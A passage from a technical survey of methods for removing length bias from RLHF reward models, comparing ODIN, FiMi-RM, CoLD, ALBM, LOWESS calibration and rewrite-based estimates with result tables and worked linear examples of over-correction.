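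For average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's front was above the ordinary reward model's with both PPO and ReMax (the original Vicuna averaged 220 tokens). Taking the best of many runs usually favors the method with more runs. The ordinary reward model had more runs, and its search also covered reward clipping and length penalties, so the comparison if anything favored it over ODIN.

A separate comparison tested a length penalty during reinforcement learning, with four to six values of the penalty per token. The penalty improved on the uncorrected reward, but not as much as ODIN did. *ODIN* explains that the relation between reward and length keeps changing as the policy changes, so no constant penalty per token can stay right. This objection is fair, but it also applies to ODIN, because its quality head stays fixed while the policy trains.

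Eight college students also compared ODIN's policies with policies trained using the length penalty. Each comparison used 60 prompts and policies of similar average length, from 230 to 260 tokens. The students preferred ODIN in every comparison, most clearly at 260 tokens. On question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, the choice of reward model made almost no difference. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Vicuna's score rose from 32.7% to 34.6% with ODIN and to 33.9% with the ordinary reward model, both at a length of 230 tokens.

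Comparing policies at matched lengths shows which one writes better answers of a given length, but not whether it writes long answers when a prompt needs them. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 re-test in which a two-head model of this kind lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### A small network that sees only the length

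A Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relations. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero even though length completely determines the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, proposes FiMi-RM, a three-stage method that learns the shape of the relation first.

1. **Warm-up.** Train an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, and let it pick up a length bias.
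2. **Fitting.** Freeze the reward model and train a small network f to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. With r̂ = f(length), the loss is L_fit = −|ρ(r, r̂)|.
3. **Debiasing.** Alternate between the two models, eight steps at a time. The small network keeps training on L_fit. The reward model trains on the Bradley-Terry loss plus |ρ(r, r̂)|, with r̂ held constant.

The small network turns the token count into 32 sine and cosine values and passes them through two short blocks of layers. It does not receive the answer's text. It has about 6,400 parameters, compared with 7 billion in the reward model.

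In the third stage the two models work against each other. The small network looks for any function of length that still correlates with the reward, and the reward model then reduces that correlation. In theory, the highest squared correlation that any function of length can reach is

Var(average reward at each length) / Var(reward).

This is zero only if the average reward is the same at every length. That condition is stricter than ODIN's and is also the goal of LOWESS calibration. DIR, by Li, Cheng and colleagues, is stricter in a different way, because it penalises mutual information instead of correlation.

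Unlike the bias experts described so far, the small network takes no part in predicting preferences. In ODIN, the length head can account for a choice that depended on length, so that choice pushes the quality head less. FiMi-RM's reward model has to account for every choice alone, so pairs in which people chose the longer answer keep pushing it towards rewarding length, while the penalty pushes it away. During the third stage, the preference loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566 as the reward model lost a feature that had helped it predict choices.

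One also cannot subtract r̂ from the reward, as one can with a LOWESS curve. The absolute value of the correlation does not depend on the scale or sign of r̂, so the network learns the shape of the bias but not its size in reward points.

On short assistant dialogues, the fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight decline in places. A fixed penalty per token can't match this shape, because a penalty that is right for short answers penalizes long ones too much, and a lower penalty leaves some of the bias among short answers. The bend at 100 tokens probably depends on the data, since typical answers in these experiments were not much longer than that.

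### A length penalty, ODIN and FiMi-RM compared

Zhao and colleagues trained the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B as reward models on about 30,000 pairs from rm-static, part of Anthropic's conversation data. They compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model, with a post-hoc penalty proportional to length, and with ODIN. They did not test LOWESS calibration or a product of experts, so the only post-hoc method in the comparison was the length penalty, which is the crudest.

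| Reward model | Qwen: better answer longer | Qwen: better answer shorter | Qwen: all pairs | Gemma: better answer longer | Gemma: better answer shorter | Gemma: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

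FiMi-RM came closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed, because losses on the 58% of pairs where the better answer was longer roughly cancelled the gains on the rest. FiMi-RM's reward model also learned from less preference data, because the steps that trained the small network used up examples without updating the reward model. It received roughly 590 updates, compared with 938 for the ordinary reward model, which also made training about 25% faster.

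The length penalty had so little effect that a larger one would probably have done better, so the result is weak evidence that joint training beats post-hoc adjustment in general.

Zhao and colleagues used best-of-8 and DPO to get policies from each reward model. For DPO, each reward model relabelled the same 8,000 pairs. GPT-4 judged the policies' answers against those of the model before preference training. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, the raw win rate and the average length in characters.

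| Reward model | Qwen, best-of-8 | Gemma, best-of-8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 / 73.8 / 638 | 62.9 / 65.8 / 756 | 58.6 / 61.7 / 1089 | 57.4 / 59.8 / 1135 |
| Length penalty | 69.2 / 74.5 / 620 | 62.7 / 65.6 / 712 | 57.7 / 62.9 / 980 | 57.8 / 60.0 / 1077 |
| ODIN | 71.4 / 75.6 / 512 | 63.5 / 65.2 / 684 | 58.9 / 63.2 / 1044 | 58.0 / 61.2 / 905 |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 / 76.4 / 543 | 66.7 / 67.8 / 534 | 62.2 / 67.3 / 757 | 59.5 / 61.6 / 773 |

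The raw win rates are the best evidence here. LOWESS mostly lowered them in the experiments by Shinoda and colleagues. FiMi-RM shortened answers and raised both kinds of win rate in all four settings, even though a judge biased toward length should penalize shorter answers. With GRPO on Qwen, the raw win rate rose from 72.7% to 75.9% and average length fell from 1,285 to 999 characters, but this test compared FiMi-RM only with the ordinary reward model.

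Some of the differences are too small to interpret. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN in the first column could be due to chance. Its leads with Gemma under best-of-8 and with Qwen under DPO are larger.

In best-of-8 selection, ODIN mostly shifted choices from long answers to medium ones, while FiMi-RM chose more short answers. A score that peaks at medium lengths can have almost no linear correlation with length, so one would expect ODIN's purely linear penalty to leave this kind of bias.

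To test how much the curve matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and repeated the best-of-8 test on Qwen. The length-controlled win rate was 71.7%, compared with 72.6% for the full method and 71.4% for ODIN. A straight line in length has the same absolute correlation with the reward as length itself, so this version is an ordinary reward model with ODIN's penalty on the quality score, added late in training. It matched ODIN without using a length head, which suggests that the decorrelation penalty accounts for most of the benefit in both methods.

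Other choices mattered about as much. Leaving the small network fixed during the third stage gave 71.2%, and training everything together from the start gave 71.5%. A polynomial curve gave 67.1%, slightly worse than no correction, so a badly fitted flexible curve can also do harm.

On RLHFlow, a broader dataset with much longer answers, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 62.0% to 66.6% but shortened answers only from 1,627 to 1,595 characters. There may be little to correct if the reward for long answers already barely changes with length. Zhao and colleagues also leave open whether human preferences are unrelated to length, which is an assumption behind the penalty.

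### Subtracting the bias model at the end

ODIN and FiMi-RM discard the bias model after training. *CoLD*, by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, keeps it and subtracts its output from each score, so the method combines joint training with post-hoc adjustment.

CoLD corrects process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. A step's score r lies between 0 and 1 and should reflect whether the reasoning is correct so far. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues found that repeating a step's text or making it wordier raised its score, although the mathematics was the same.

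The bias estimator b is a language model with half a billion parameters, trained alongside a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. It reads the step itself, with random shifts to the numbers that identify its tokens, so that it can learn little about the meaning. Training multiplies the two outputs, r̂ = r · σ(b), and minimises

L = cross-entropy(r̂, correctness label) + 0.1 · ρ(r, length)² − 0.5 · ρ(b, length)².

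The cross-entropy term makes the combined score predict whether a step is correct. The other terms push r away from length and b towards it, as in ODIN. When scoring new solutions, CoLD uses

r* = r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length,

which is the same as (r − c) · σ(b) − α · length. With c = 1.1, a value that generally worked well, the bracket is always negative, so a higher bias estimate lowers the score. For example, if r is 0.9, raising σ(b) from 0.3 to 0.6 changes the first part of the score from −0.06 to −0.12.

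This formula is harder to interpret than subtracting a fitted curve. The same bias estimate lowers the score of a doubtful step more than that of a good one. With c = 0.7, the best value for one of the models tested, a higher bias estimate raises the score of any step with r above 0.7. Because the loss uses the squared correlation, b can also fall with length instead of rising. *CoLD* derives the subtraction from a causal argument about what a step would score with its correctness removed, but nobody can observe such a step, and the paper acknowledges that its estimator is only a proxy.

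The main test used 16 candidate solutions to each problem, eight originals and a padded version of each. The reward model picked the solution whose weakest step scored highest. The problems came from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GSM-Plus (altered school problems). The first two columns below give the accuracy and average length of the chosen solutions when Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the originals. The other columns give average accuracy over both problem sets for two smaller models.

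| Correction | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, GSM-Plus | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% / 556 | 71.0% / 325 | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Length penalty | 44.8% / 495 | 71.5% / 300 | 48.4% | 44.7% |
| Product of experts | 45.8% / 436 | 72.5% / 303 | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| LOWESS | 39.0% / 591 | 69.6% / 300 | 41.2% | 37.1% |
| CoLD, reward model frozen | 48.0% / 370 | 72.1% / 259 | 49.2% | 45.5% |
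| CoLD, joint training | 49.2% / 313 | 73.8% / 203 | 49.3% | 45.9% |

Accuracy is the more useful measure here because large reductions in length were easy to achieve. Half the candidates were deliberately padded copies, and choosing an original over its copy shortens the result without changing the answer.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues tested LOWESS and a product of experts, which Zhao and colleagues did not. LOWESS did worst, and on MATH500 it led to longer solutions than no correction. This could be because it fitted one curve across all problems. Hard problems tend to need longer steps and may get lower scores, so the curve can slope downwards even if the reward model prefers the longer of two equivalent steps. Subtracting the curve would then add to the bias. This result is a reason for caution about using one curve for problems of very different difficulty, but it is weaker evidence about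 LOWESS on chat answers, for which Huang and colleagues designed it.

In CoLD's ablations on MATH500 with Llama's solutions, most of the accuracy gain came from joint training and the bias estimator, while most of the shortening came from the fixed per-token length penalty. Without the penalty, the two learned parts raised accuracy from 44.8% to 48.2% but cut solution length only from 556 to 495. Adding the penalty raised accuracy to 49.2% and cut length to 313.

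Removing the noise from the estimator's input lowered accuracy by about two points on both problem sets. This is consistent with the concern that Shen and colleagues' bias expert had learned to judge content. In a single example, the estimator with noisy input gave similar outputs for a correct and an incorrect version of the same step.

CoLD also helped choose among solutions from stronger models. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the correction made solutions shorter and more accurate, but this result appears only in a graph.

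The frozen version of CoLD allows a rare direct comparison of the two approaches. It trains the bias estimator on an existing process reward model and applies the same formula afterwards, so it is a post-hoc adjustment. Joint training improved average accuracy over the frozen version by 1.4 points on Llama's solutions, but by only 0.1 and 0.4 points on those of the two smaller models. The frozen version also works on reward models that other people have trained. It raised the MATH500 accuracy of one published model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from 45.0% to 49.0% on Llama's solutions. Training the estimator alone took about three hours on one consumer graphics card, while joint training took about five hours on four data-centre GPUs.

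## When the two approaches agree and when they differ

CoLD's joint training beat its post-hoc version by only 0.1 to 1.4 points of accuracy. A small linear example helps explain why the two approaches can give such similar results and make the same mistake.

Let q be an answer's quality and c its length, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Better answers tend to be longer, so q and c have a correlation of 0.5. The reward model judges quality perfectly but adds a bonus for length:

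r = q + 0.4c.

The ideal correction subtracts 0.4c and leaves q. Developers see only r and c, however, so they have to estimate the bonus.

### What subtraction removes

Post-hoc adjustment regresses the scores on length. Because c has a variance of 1, the slope equals the covariance of r and c:

Cov(q + 0.4c, c) = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

The 0.4 is the bonus, and the 0.5 comes from longer answers being better on average. Subtracting 0.9c removes both and leaves q − 0.5c.

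| Answer | Quality | Length | Original score | After subtracting 0.9c | After subtracting 0.4c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Short | 0.8 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The long answer is better, but it loses after the fitted correction. The corrected score is uncorrelated with length, so it would pass a simple test for length bias, but it measures quality less well than the original score. Its correlation with q is 0.87, compared with 0.96 for r. If q and c are normally distributed, r puts 91% of random pairs in the right order and the corrected score only 83%. The zero-margin assumption of Huang and colleagues rules out this case.

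The result doesn't depend on the size of the bonus. If the bonus is b and the correlation between quality and length is ρ, the slope is b + ρ, and subtracting (b + ρ)c leaves q − ρc. With ρ = 0.5, a reward model with no length bias would also end up at q − 0.5c. This may be why LOWESS left eight different reward models about equally gameable.

Subtraction still helps when quality and length are only weakly related. The next table keeps the bonus at 0.4 and changes the correlation.

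| Correlation of quality and length | Fitted slope | Corrected score | Correlation with quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | q + 0.2c | 0.92 → 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.4 | q | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | q − 0.2c | 0.94 → 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | q − 0.5c | 0.96 → 0.87 |

At a correlation of 0.5, full subtraction improves the score only if the bonus is larger than 1, meaning the reward model gives length more weight than quality. In the first row, where shorter answers tend to be better, the regression subtracts too little, as it probably did on RewardBench.

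Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of over-correction. Sometimes the correction is too large, and scaling it down solves the problem. In the main example, applying 44% of the fitted correction would leave exactly q. In other cases the feature itself contributes to quality, and rescaling generally can't recover what the correction removed. This could happen if extra length makes some answers better and others worse.

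### The regression that would recover the bonus

Regressing r on both length and quality gives the right coefficient for length, 0.4. This follows from the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which states that a variable's coefficient in a regression with several variables equals its coefficient in a regression that uses only the part of that variable the others don't predict. In the example, quality predicts 0.5q of an answer's length. The rest, c − 0.5q, has a variance of 0.75 and a covariance of 0.3 with r, so the coefficient is 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4.

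*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the other variables' influence must be removed from the regressor, but not necessarily from the outcome. In reward correction, one must therefore separate length from quality before estimating the effect of length, which adjusting the scores alone can't do.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem can't determine which variables belong in the regression, because it is a fact of linear algebra that requires no assumptions about how the data arose, as *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) notes. Lamparth and colleagues describe single-feature subtraction as an application of the theorem, but the other variables in their regression are surface features such as confidence or flattery. Adding these variables keeps their effects out of the length coefficient, but the coefficient still includes the effect of quality. Lamparth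 and colleagues therefore call these corrections associational, meaning that they remove a statistical association with length on one dataset, which may differ from the causal effect of length.

An imperfect measure of quality helps only partly. If human ratings equal q plus noise with the same variance as q, a regression on length and ratings gives a length coefficient of 0.69, somewhat closer to 0.9 than to 0.4.

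Other fields have had similar trouble with residuals, the part of an outcome that a regression leaves unexplained. Accounting researchers often regress an outcome on some variables, then use the residuals as the outcome of a second regression. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that this biases the second set of coefficients by an amount that depends on the correlations between the variables, and that it can produce both false positives and false negatives. In our example, the residual is q − 0.5c. Regressing it on q gives a slope of 0.75, although each unit of quality adds a full unit to the original score.

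*On the misuse of residuals in ecology* criticises the use of residuals to compare groups, a method it found in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999. One of its objections is that the method uses a different slope from analysis of covariance, which estimates group differences and the slope together. The same problem can affect comparisons of language models. Suppose model B's answers are on average one unit better and one unit longer than model A's, and quality is unrelated to length within each model. With the bonus of 0.4 per unit of length, B leads by 1.4. Analysis of covariance finds the slope of 0.4 within each model and reduces the lead to the correct 1.0. If each model supplies half of the answers and lengths within each have a variance of 1, a single line fitted to all the answers has a slope of 0.6 and reduces the lead to 0.8. Chatbot Arena's regression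 resembles analysis of covariance because it estimates model strengths and style weights together. Fitting one LOWESS curve to every model's answers resembles the residual method.

Differences between prompts cause a similar error. Lamparth and colleagues describe how to correct it by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the slope. This removes the error caused by prompts that get both long answers and high scores, but it would not help in the main example if better answers to the same prompt also tend to be longer.

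### The same example in joint training

Suppose people choose between answers according to r = q + 0.4c, and a main expert and a bias expert learn together to predict those choices. The predictions depend only on the sum of the two experts' scores, so many ways of dividing r between them fit the choices equally well.

| Bias expert | Main expert | Main expert's correlation with quality | Main expert's correlation with length |
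|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q + 0.4c | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 0.4c | q | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9c | q − 0.5c | 0.87 | 0 |
| 1.4c | q − c | 0.50 | −0.50 |

All four rows predict people's choices equally well, so collecting more preference data would not help identify the right one. The settings that determine the split in Shen and colleagues' method have no known relation to the true bonus of 0.4.

Training the bias expert first and freezing it determines how the reward is split between the two experts. With squared error as the loss, a linear bias expert whose only input is length learns 0.9c, the same line that post-hoc adjustment fits. The main expert then learns the remainder, q − 0.5c. With the logistic loss that reward models use, quality differences that can't be detected from length act like noise and reduce the bias expert's slope to about 0.7. The main expert then learns roughly q − 0.3c, a milder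 over-correction.

ODIN's decorrelation penalty also leads back to subtraction. Write the main expert as aq + dc and the bias expert as tc. Zero correlation between the main expert and length requires

0.5a + d = 0, so d = −0.5a.

The two experts must also add up to q + 0.4c. This gives a = 1, d = −0.5 and t = 0.9, so the main expert is again q − 0.5c. With squared error, FiMi-RM has the same solution even though its preference loss has no bias term, because q − 0.5c is the closest score to r that has no correlation with length. In practice both methods use penalties, so some correlation can remain after training.

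In the linear case, a regression and a decorrelation penalty agree exactly if both aim for zero correlation on the same data. The ideal main expert in the table has a correlation of 0.5 with length, which both methods would remove, so a developer who switches from regression to ODIN would still over-correct.

### What the timing changes

The main advantage of correcting during training is that it can change what the network learns. Regression adjustment can only use information already in the score. If length was so easy to learn that the reward model never picked up some aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, the adjustment can't add it. Joint training reduces the influence of pairs that length already explains, which leaves more of the training signal for other features.

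There is little evidence that this happens on a useful scale. ODIN and FiMi-RM predicted people's choices about as well as ordinary reward models did. This test is harsh because the choices themselves favour length, but a large improvement in how well the models measured quality should have been visible. The most direct evidence is CoLD's small advantage over its frozen version.

Timing can also matter when length interacts with other features. For example, a reward model might score answers as r = (1 − 0.3c)q, giving quality q less weight as length c increases. A one-unit difference in quality then changes the score by 1.3 for short answers (c = −1) but only 0.7 for long ones (c = 1). Subtracting a function of length can't fix this, because it leaves the effect of quality on the score unchanged. Joint training might prevent the problem, although a penalty on the correlation between score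 and length doesn't target it.

When length bias varies with the prompt, the correction's inputs can matter more than its timing. If the length bonus is 0.8 on half of the prompts and zero on the rest, a single fitted slope leaves a bonus on the first half and creates a penalty on the second. A jointly trained bias expert that takes only length as input does the same. Either approach could let the slope vary with the prompt.

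Both approaches require deciding how much of the relation between score and length is legitimate. LOWESS, ODIN and FiMi-RM all treat the whole relation as bias.

### How much of length is quality

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), Hu, Song and colleagues argue that LLM judges mostly reward the information in longer answers. They split an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency. Information mass, which they measure with conditional entropy, grows with length. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions under various prompts, then judge the results against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%.

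This is good evidence that the judge did not score answers on length alone, but weaker evidence that the extra detail was useful, because the same model wrote and judged the answers. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against itself from 50% to 70%, which could reflect better answers or a judge that overrates detail. Hu and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-4 chose a verbose answer and people chose the concise one. Repeating an answer three times is conspicuous, so a judge could penalise it and still reward subtler padding, as Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

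In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response length depends on the prompt, and that a request to explain something to a five-year-old calls for more detail than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Their paper contains the re-test of ODIN that Lamparth and colleagues cite. Bu, Huo and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B reward models on WebGPT and divided the pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups.

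| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Error rate, length-neutral | Error rate, length-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The last column overstates the harm. Bu and colleagues formed the groups by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by judging which prompts need detail. As with LOWESS, we should expect some loss on pairs where the chosen answer is longer. The drop in overall accuracy, from 62.2% to 57.9%, is better evidence of over-correction, though some of the lost accuracy may originally have come from reproducing people's own bias.

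Their method, ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), keeps ODIN's quality and length heads and adds a third head that reads the prompt. The final reward is

quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

In the linear example, this adds some length back to q − 0.5c, by an amount that varies by prompt. GPT-4o compared answers from policies trained with PPO. It preferred the ALBM policy's answers to those of the ordinary reward model's policy in 37% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 28%. The ODIN policy's answers were preferred to the ordinary policy's in 28% of comparisons, and the ordinary policy's in 31%. ALBM's answers were also longer than ODIN's on average (228 compared with 206), which may have helped with this judge.

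ALBM learns the prompt weights from people's choices, so it can't determine how much length is legitimate. If people overvalue length on legal questions, the model will learn to do so too. On four categories of Reddit questions, its reliance on length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did. That is a success at predicting ratings, but those ratings may contain the bias the correction was meant to remove.

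### Estimating the bonus by rewriting answers

A more direct way to separate the 0.4 from the 0.9 is to change an answer's length but not its quality and see how the score changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) prompts GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. But GPT-4o also tends to fix typos and tidy the style, so comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effects of length and polishing.

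Their solution is to rewrite twice. They shorten a long answer and then lengthen the shortened version, and for a short answer they do the reverse. They ignore the original's score and compare the two rewrites:

estimated effect = score of the longer rewrite − score of the shorter rewrite.

GPT-4o has rewritten both versions, so the effect of its unintended changes should cancel out. The average is an unbiased estimate of the causal effect if those changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score separately from everything else.

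Reber and colleagues tested this on an effect that should be zero. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the initial vowel affected a reward model's scores. As they added more typos, the simple difference in average scores and the single-rewrite estimate both moved away from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect of length stayed near zero even when they selected the data so that long reviews were mostly positive.

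On several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length were much smaller than the observational differences between long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of observational measurement. They also compared FsfairX with OffsetBias, a reward model designed to reduce FsfairX's biases. Length bias improved less than it appeared to in the observational figures, and OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity.

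The paper includes eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset, with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Between each original and its first rewrite, the longer version scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer one scored higher in only five cases, and the average gap was 0.002. One short answer's score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain did not depend on length. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but they illustrate how comparing two rewrites removes score changes that don't depend on length.

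The assumption about direction is harder to defend for length than for an initial vowel. Shortening an answer can delete facts, and lengthening it again may replace them with filler. The comparison then measures the value of filler, which is close to what we want if we are trying to isolate padding. If GPT-4o adds useful detail instead, the estimate includes some real quality. Lengthening short answers may also have a different effect from shortening long ones, and RATE can estimate the two separately.

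To use such an estimate in a post-hoc correction, a developer could divide the average effect by the average difference in length, then subtract that amount from the reward for each unit of length. In the linear example, perfect rewrites would give 0.4, and the subtraction would leave q. Fein and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they compare verbose and concise versions of correct answers. Rewriting costs more than fitting a curve, but it can be affordable. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews.

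### When a model can learn the separation

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* gives formal conditions for separating spurious from non-spurious variables. It treats a text as the product of hidden variables of both kinds, which generally can't be identified from data without further assumptions. Its method, CARD (causal reward disentanglement), first learns a representation of the non-spurious variables, then trains a reward model on that representation alone.

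One theorem applies when developers can measure the spurious feature, as they can with length. If three conditions hold, the non-spurious variables can be recovered up to a reversible transformation.

- The hidden variables determine the text through a reversible function.
- The distribution of the spurious variables changes enough as the measured feature changes.
- The non-spurious variables are statistically independent of the measured feature.

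The third condition excludes our example because quality and length have a correlation of 0.5. If q and c are normally distributed, the part of quality independent of length is exactly q − 0.5c, so the theorem would guarantee recovery of the over-corrected score.

CARD's experiments test flattery and misleading concepts, not this problem, and the researchers built the spurious associations into the data. For example, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to correct answers in the training data, then changed how often it appeared with correct answers in the test data. On that task, CARD's worst accuracy across the test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. On the other task, it was 60% compared with 31%. Random scores reached 49% on both.

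A second theorem does not require measuring the spurious feature. It assumes several annotators whose scores are linear in the hidden variables and vary enough from person to person. Every annotator must care about all the non-spurious variables, and no spurious variable may influence all the annotators. The method then keeps what the annotators have in common. Quality and length can be correlated, so the method could in principle recover q in our example. If one annotator gives length a weight of 0.4 and another ignores it, the method removes length, but if the second annotator gives it a weight of 0.1, the method treats length as part of quality. Annotators who all follow the same instruction to prefer informative answers could easily all favor long ones.

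## What a policy does to a corrected reward

Developers fit a correction to existing answers. The policy then writes new ones, and training favours those the corrected reward overrates, so errors that were small on average can have a large effect. Such an error may be present even before the policy changes, if the correction estimated the effect of length by comparing answers to different prompts, because training compares answers to the same prompt.

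### One slope for many prompts

Suppose a batch contains two answers to each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score | Score after subtracting the pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 500 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 600 | 3 | 0.18 |

Length has no effect on the score within either prompt. A single line fitted to all four points still rises by 0.47 per 100 tokens, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, which makes the correction look perfect even though the shorter answer now scores 0.47 higher on both prompts.

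Best-of-N and GRPO only compare answers to the same prompt. With the original scores, best-of-2 favored neither length, but with the corrected scores it always picks the shorter answer. In GRPO, answers with equal scores have zero advantage, but after the correction the advantages in each group are +1 and −1. A large difference in quality would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

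When prompts with long answers get low scores, as hard mathematics problems might, the same error adds a bonus for length.

Both errors disappear if one first subtracts each prompt's average score and average length, as described earlier:

slope = Σ (r − prompt mean of r)(c − prompt mean of c) / Σ (c − prompt mean of c)²,

where r is an answer's score, c its length, and the sums run over all answers to all prompts. In the example this gives zero, and the scores stay as they were. The formula needs at least two answers per prompt, which best-of-N and GRPO produce anyway.

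### Choosing the best of 64

Lamparth and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from a small Llama model and fitted two published corrections on some of the prompts. They then used five reward models to pick the best answer to each remaining prompt (512 from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K, a set of school math problems).

One correction was LOWESS calibration, with a single curve for all prompts. The other was Fein and colleagues' mechanistic reward shaping, which removes a direction from the reward model's final internal state. In an earlier test on RewardBench 2, this method had lowered DeBERTa's scores more for longer answers, by about 20% of the reward. Here the direction came from comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, so the correction measured length within prompts from the start.

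On AlpacaEval, LOWESS reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below compare answers chosen with each correction to answers chosen without one, and are adjusted using AlpacaEval's length control.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: uncorrected / LOWESS / direction removed | Win rate: LOWESS / direction removed |
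|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.048 / 0.005 | 50.4% / 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 / −0.099 / −0.011 | 48.7% / 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 / −0.065 / 0.087 | 50.1% / 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 / −0.138 / 0.032 | 48.2% / 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 / −0.228 / 0.041 | 51.2% / 51.8% |

On GSM8K, LOWESS raised the average within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.096, while removing the direction cut it to 0.007.

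| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: uncorrected / LOWESS / direction removed | Accuracy of chosen answers: uncorrected / LOWESS / direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 / 0.015 / −0.005 | 32.8% / 32.3% / 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 / 0.146 / 0.001 | 71.5% / 67.9% / 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 / 0.112 / −0.007 | 68.3% / 68.3% / 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 / 0.134 / −0.008 | 71.9% / 71.3% / 71.9% |
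| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 / 0.074 / −0.013 | 65.8% / 66.2% / 65.7% |

The averages make the problem look smaller than it is because they include DeBERTa, the one model with a strong length bias, on which LOWESS worked well. For the four newer models, the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval and from 0.02 to 0.12 on GSM8K. After LOWESS, all four tended to score shorter answers higher on AlpacaEval and longer answers higher on GSM8K. This matches the two-prompt example if prompts with long answers tend to score high in chat and low in mathematics.

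The same language model wrote the answers used for fitting and testing, so a change in the policy can't explain these failures. The curve described differences between prompts, which selection never uses.

The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. With LOWESS, the win rates stayed within two points of 50%, and only one reward model lost much accuracy on GSM8K. Removing the direction did better on four of the five reward models on AlpacaEval but worse on AllenAI-Llama-8B, and apart from DeBERTa it hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the length-controlled win rate can change just because the chosen answers differ in length. They ran LOWESS at full strength without tuning it, and Fein is an author of both the winning method and the comparison. The clearest result is that a pooled correlation near zero is of little use for predicting which answers best-of-N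 will select.

### When the pressure moves to another feature

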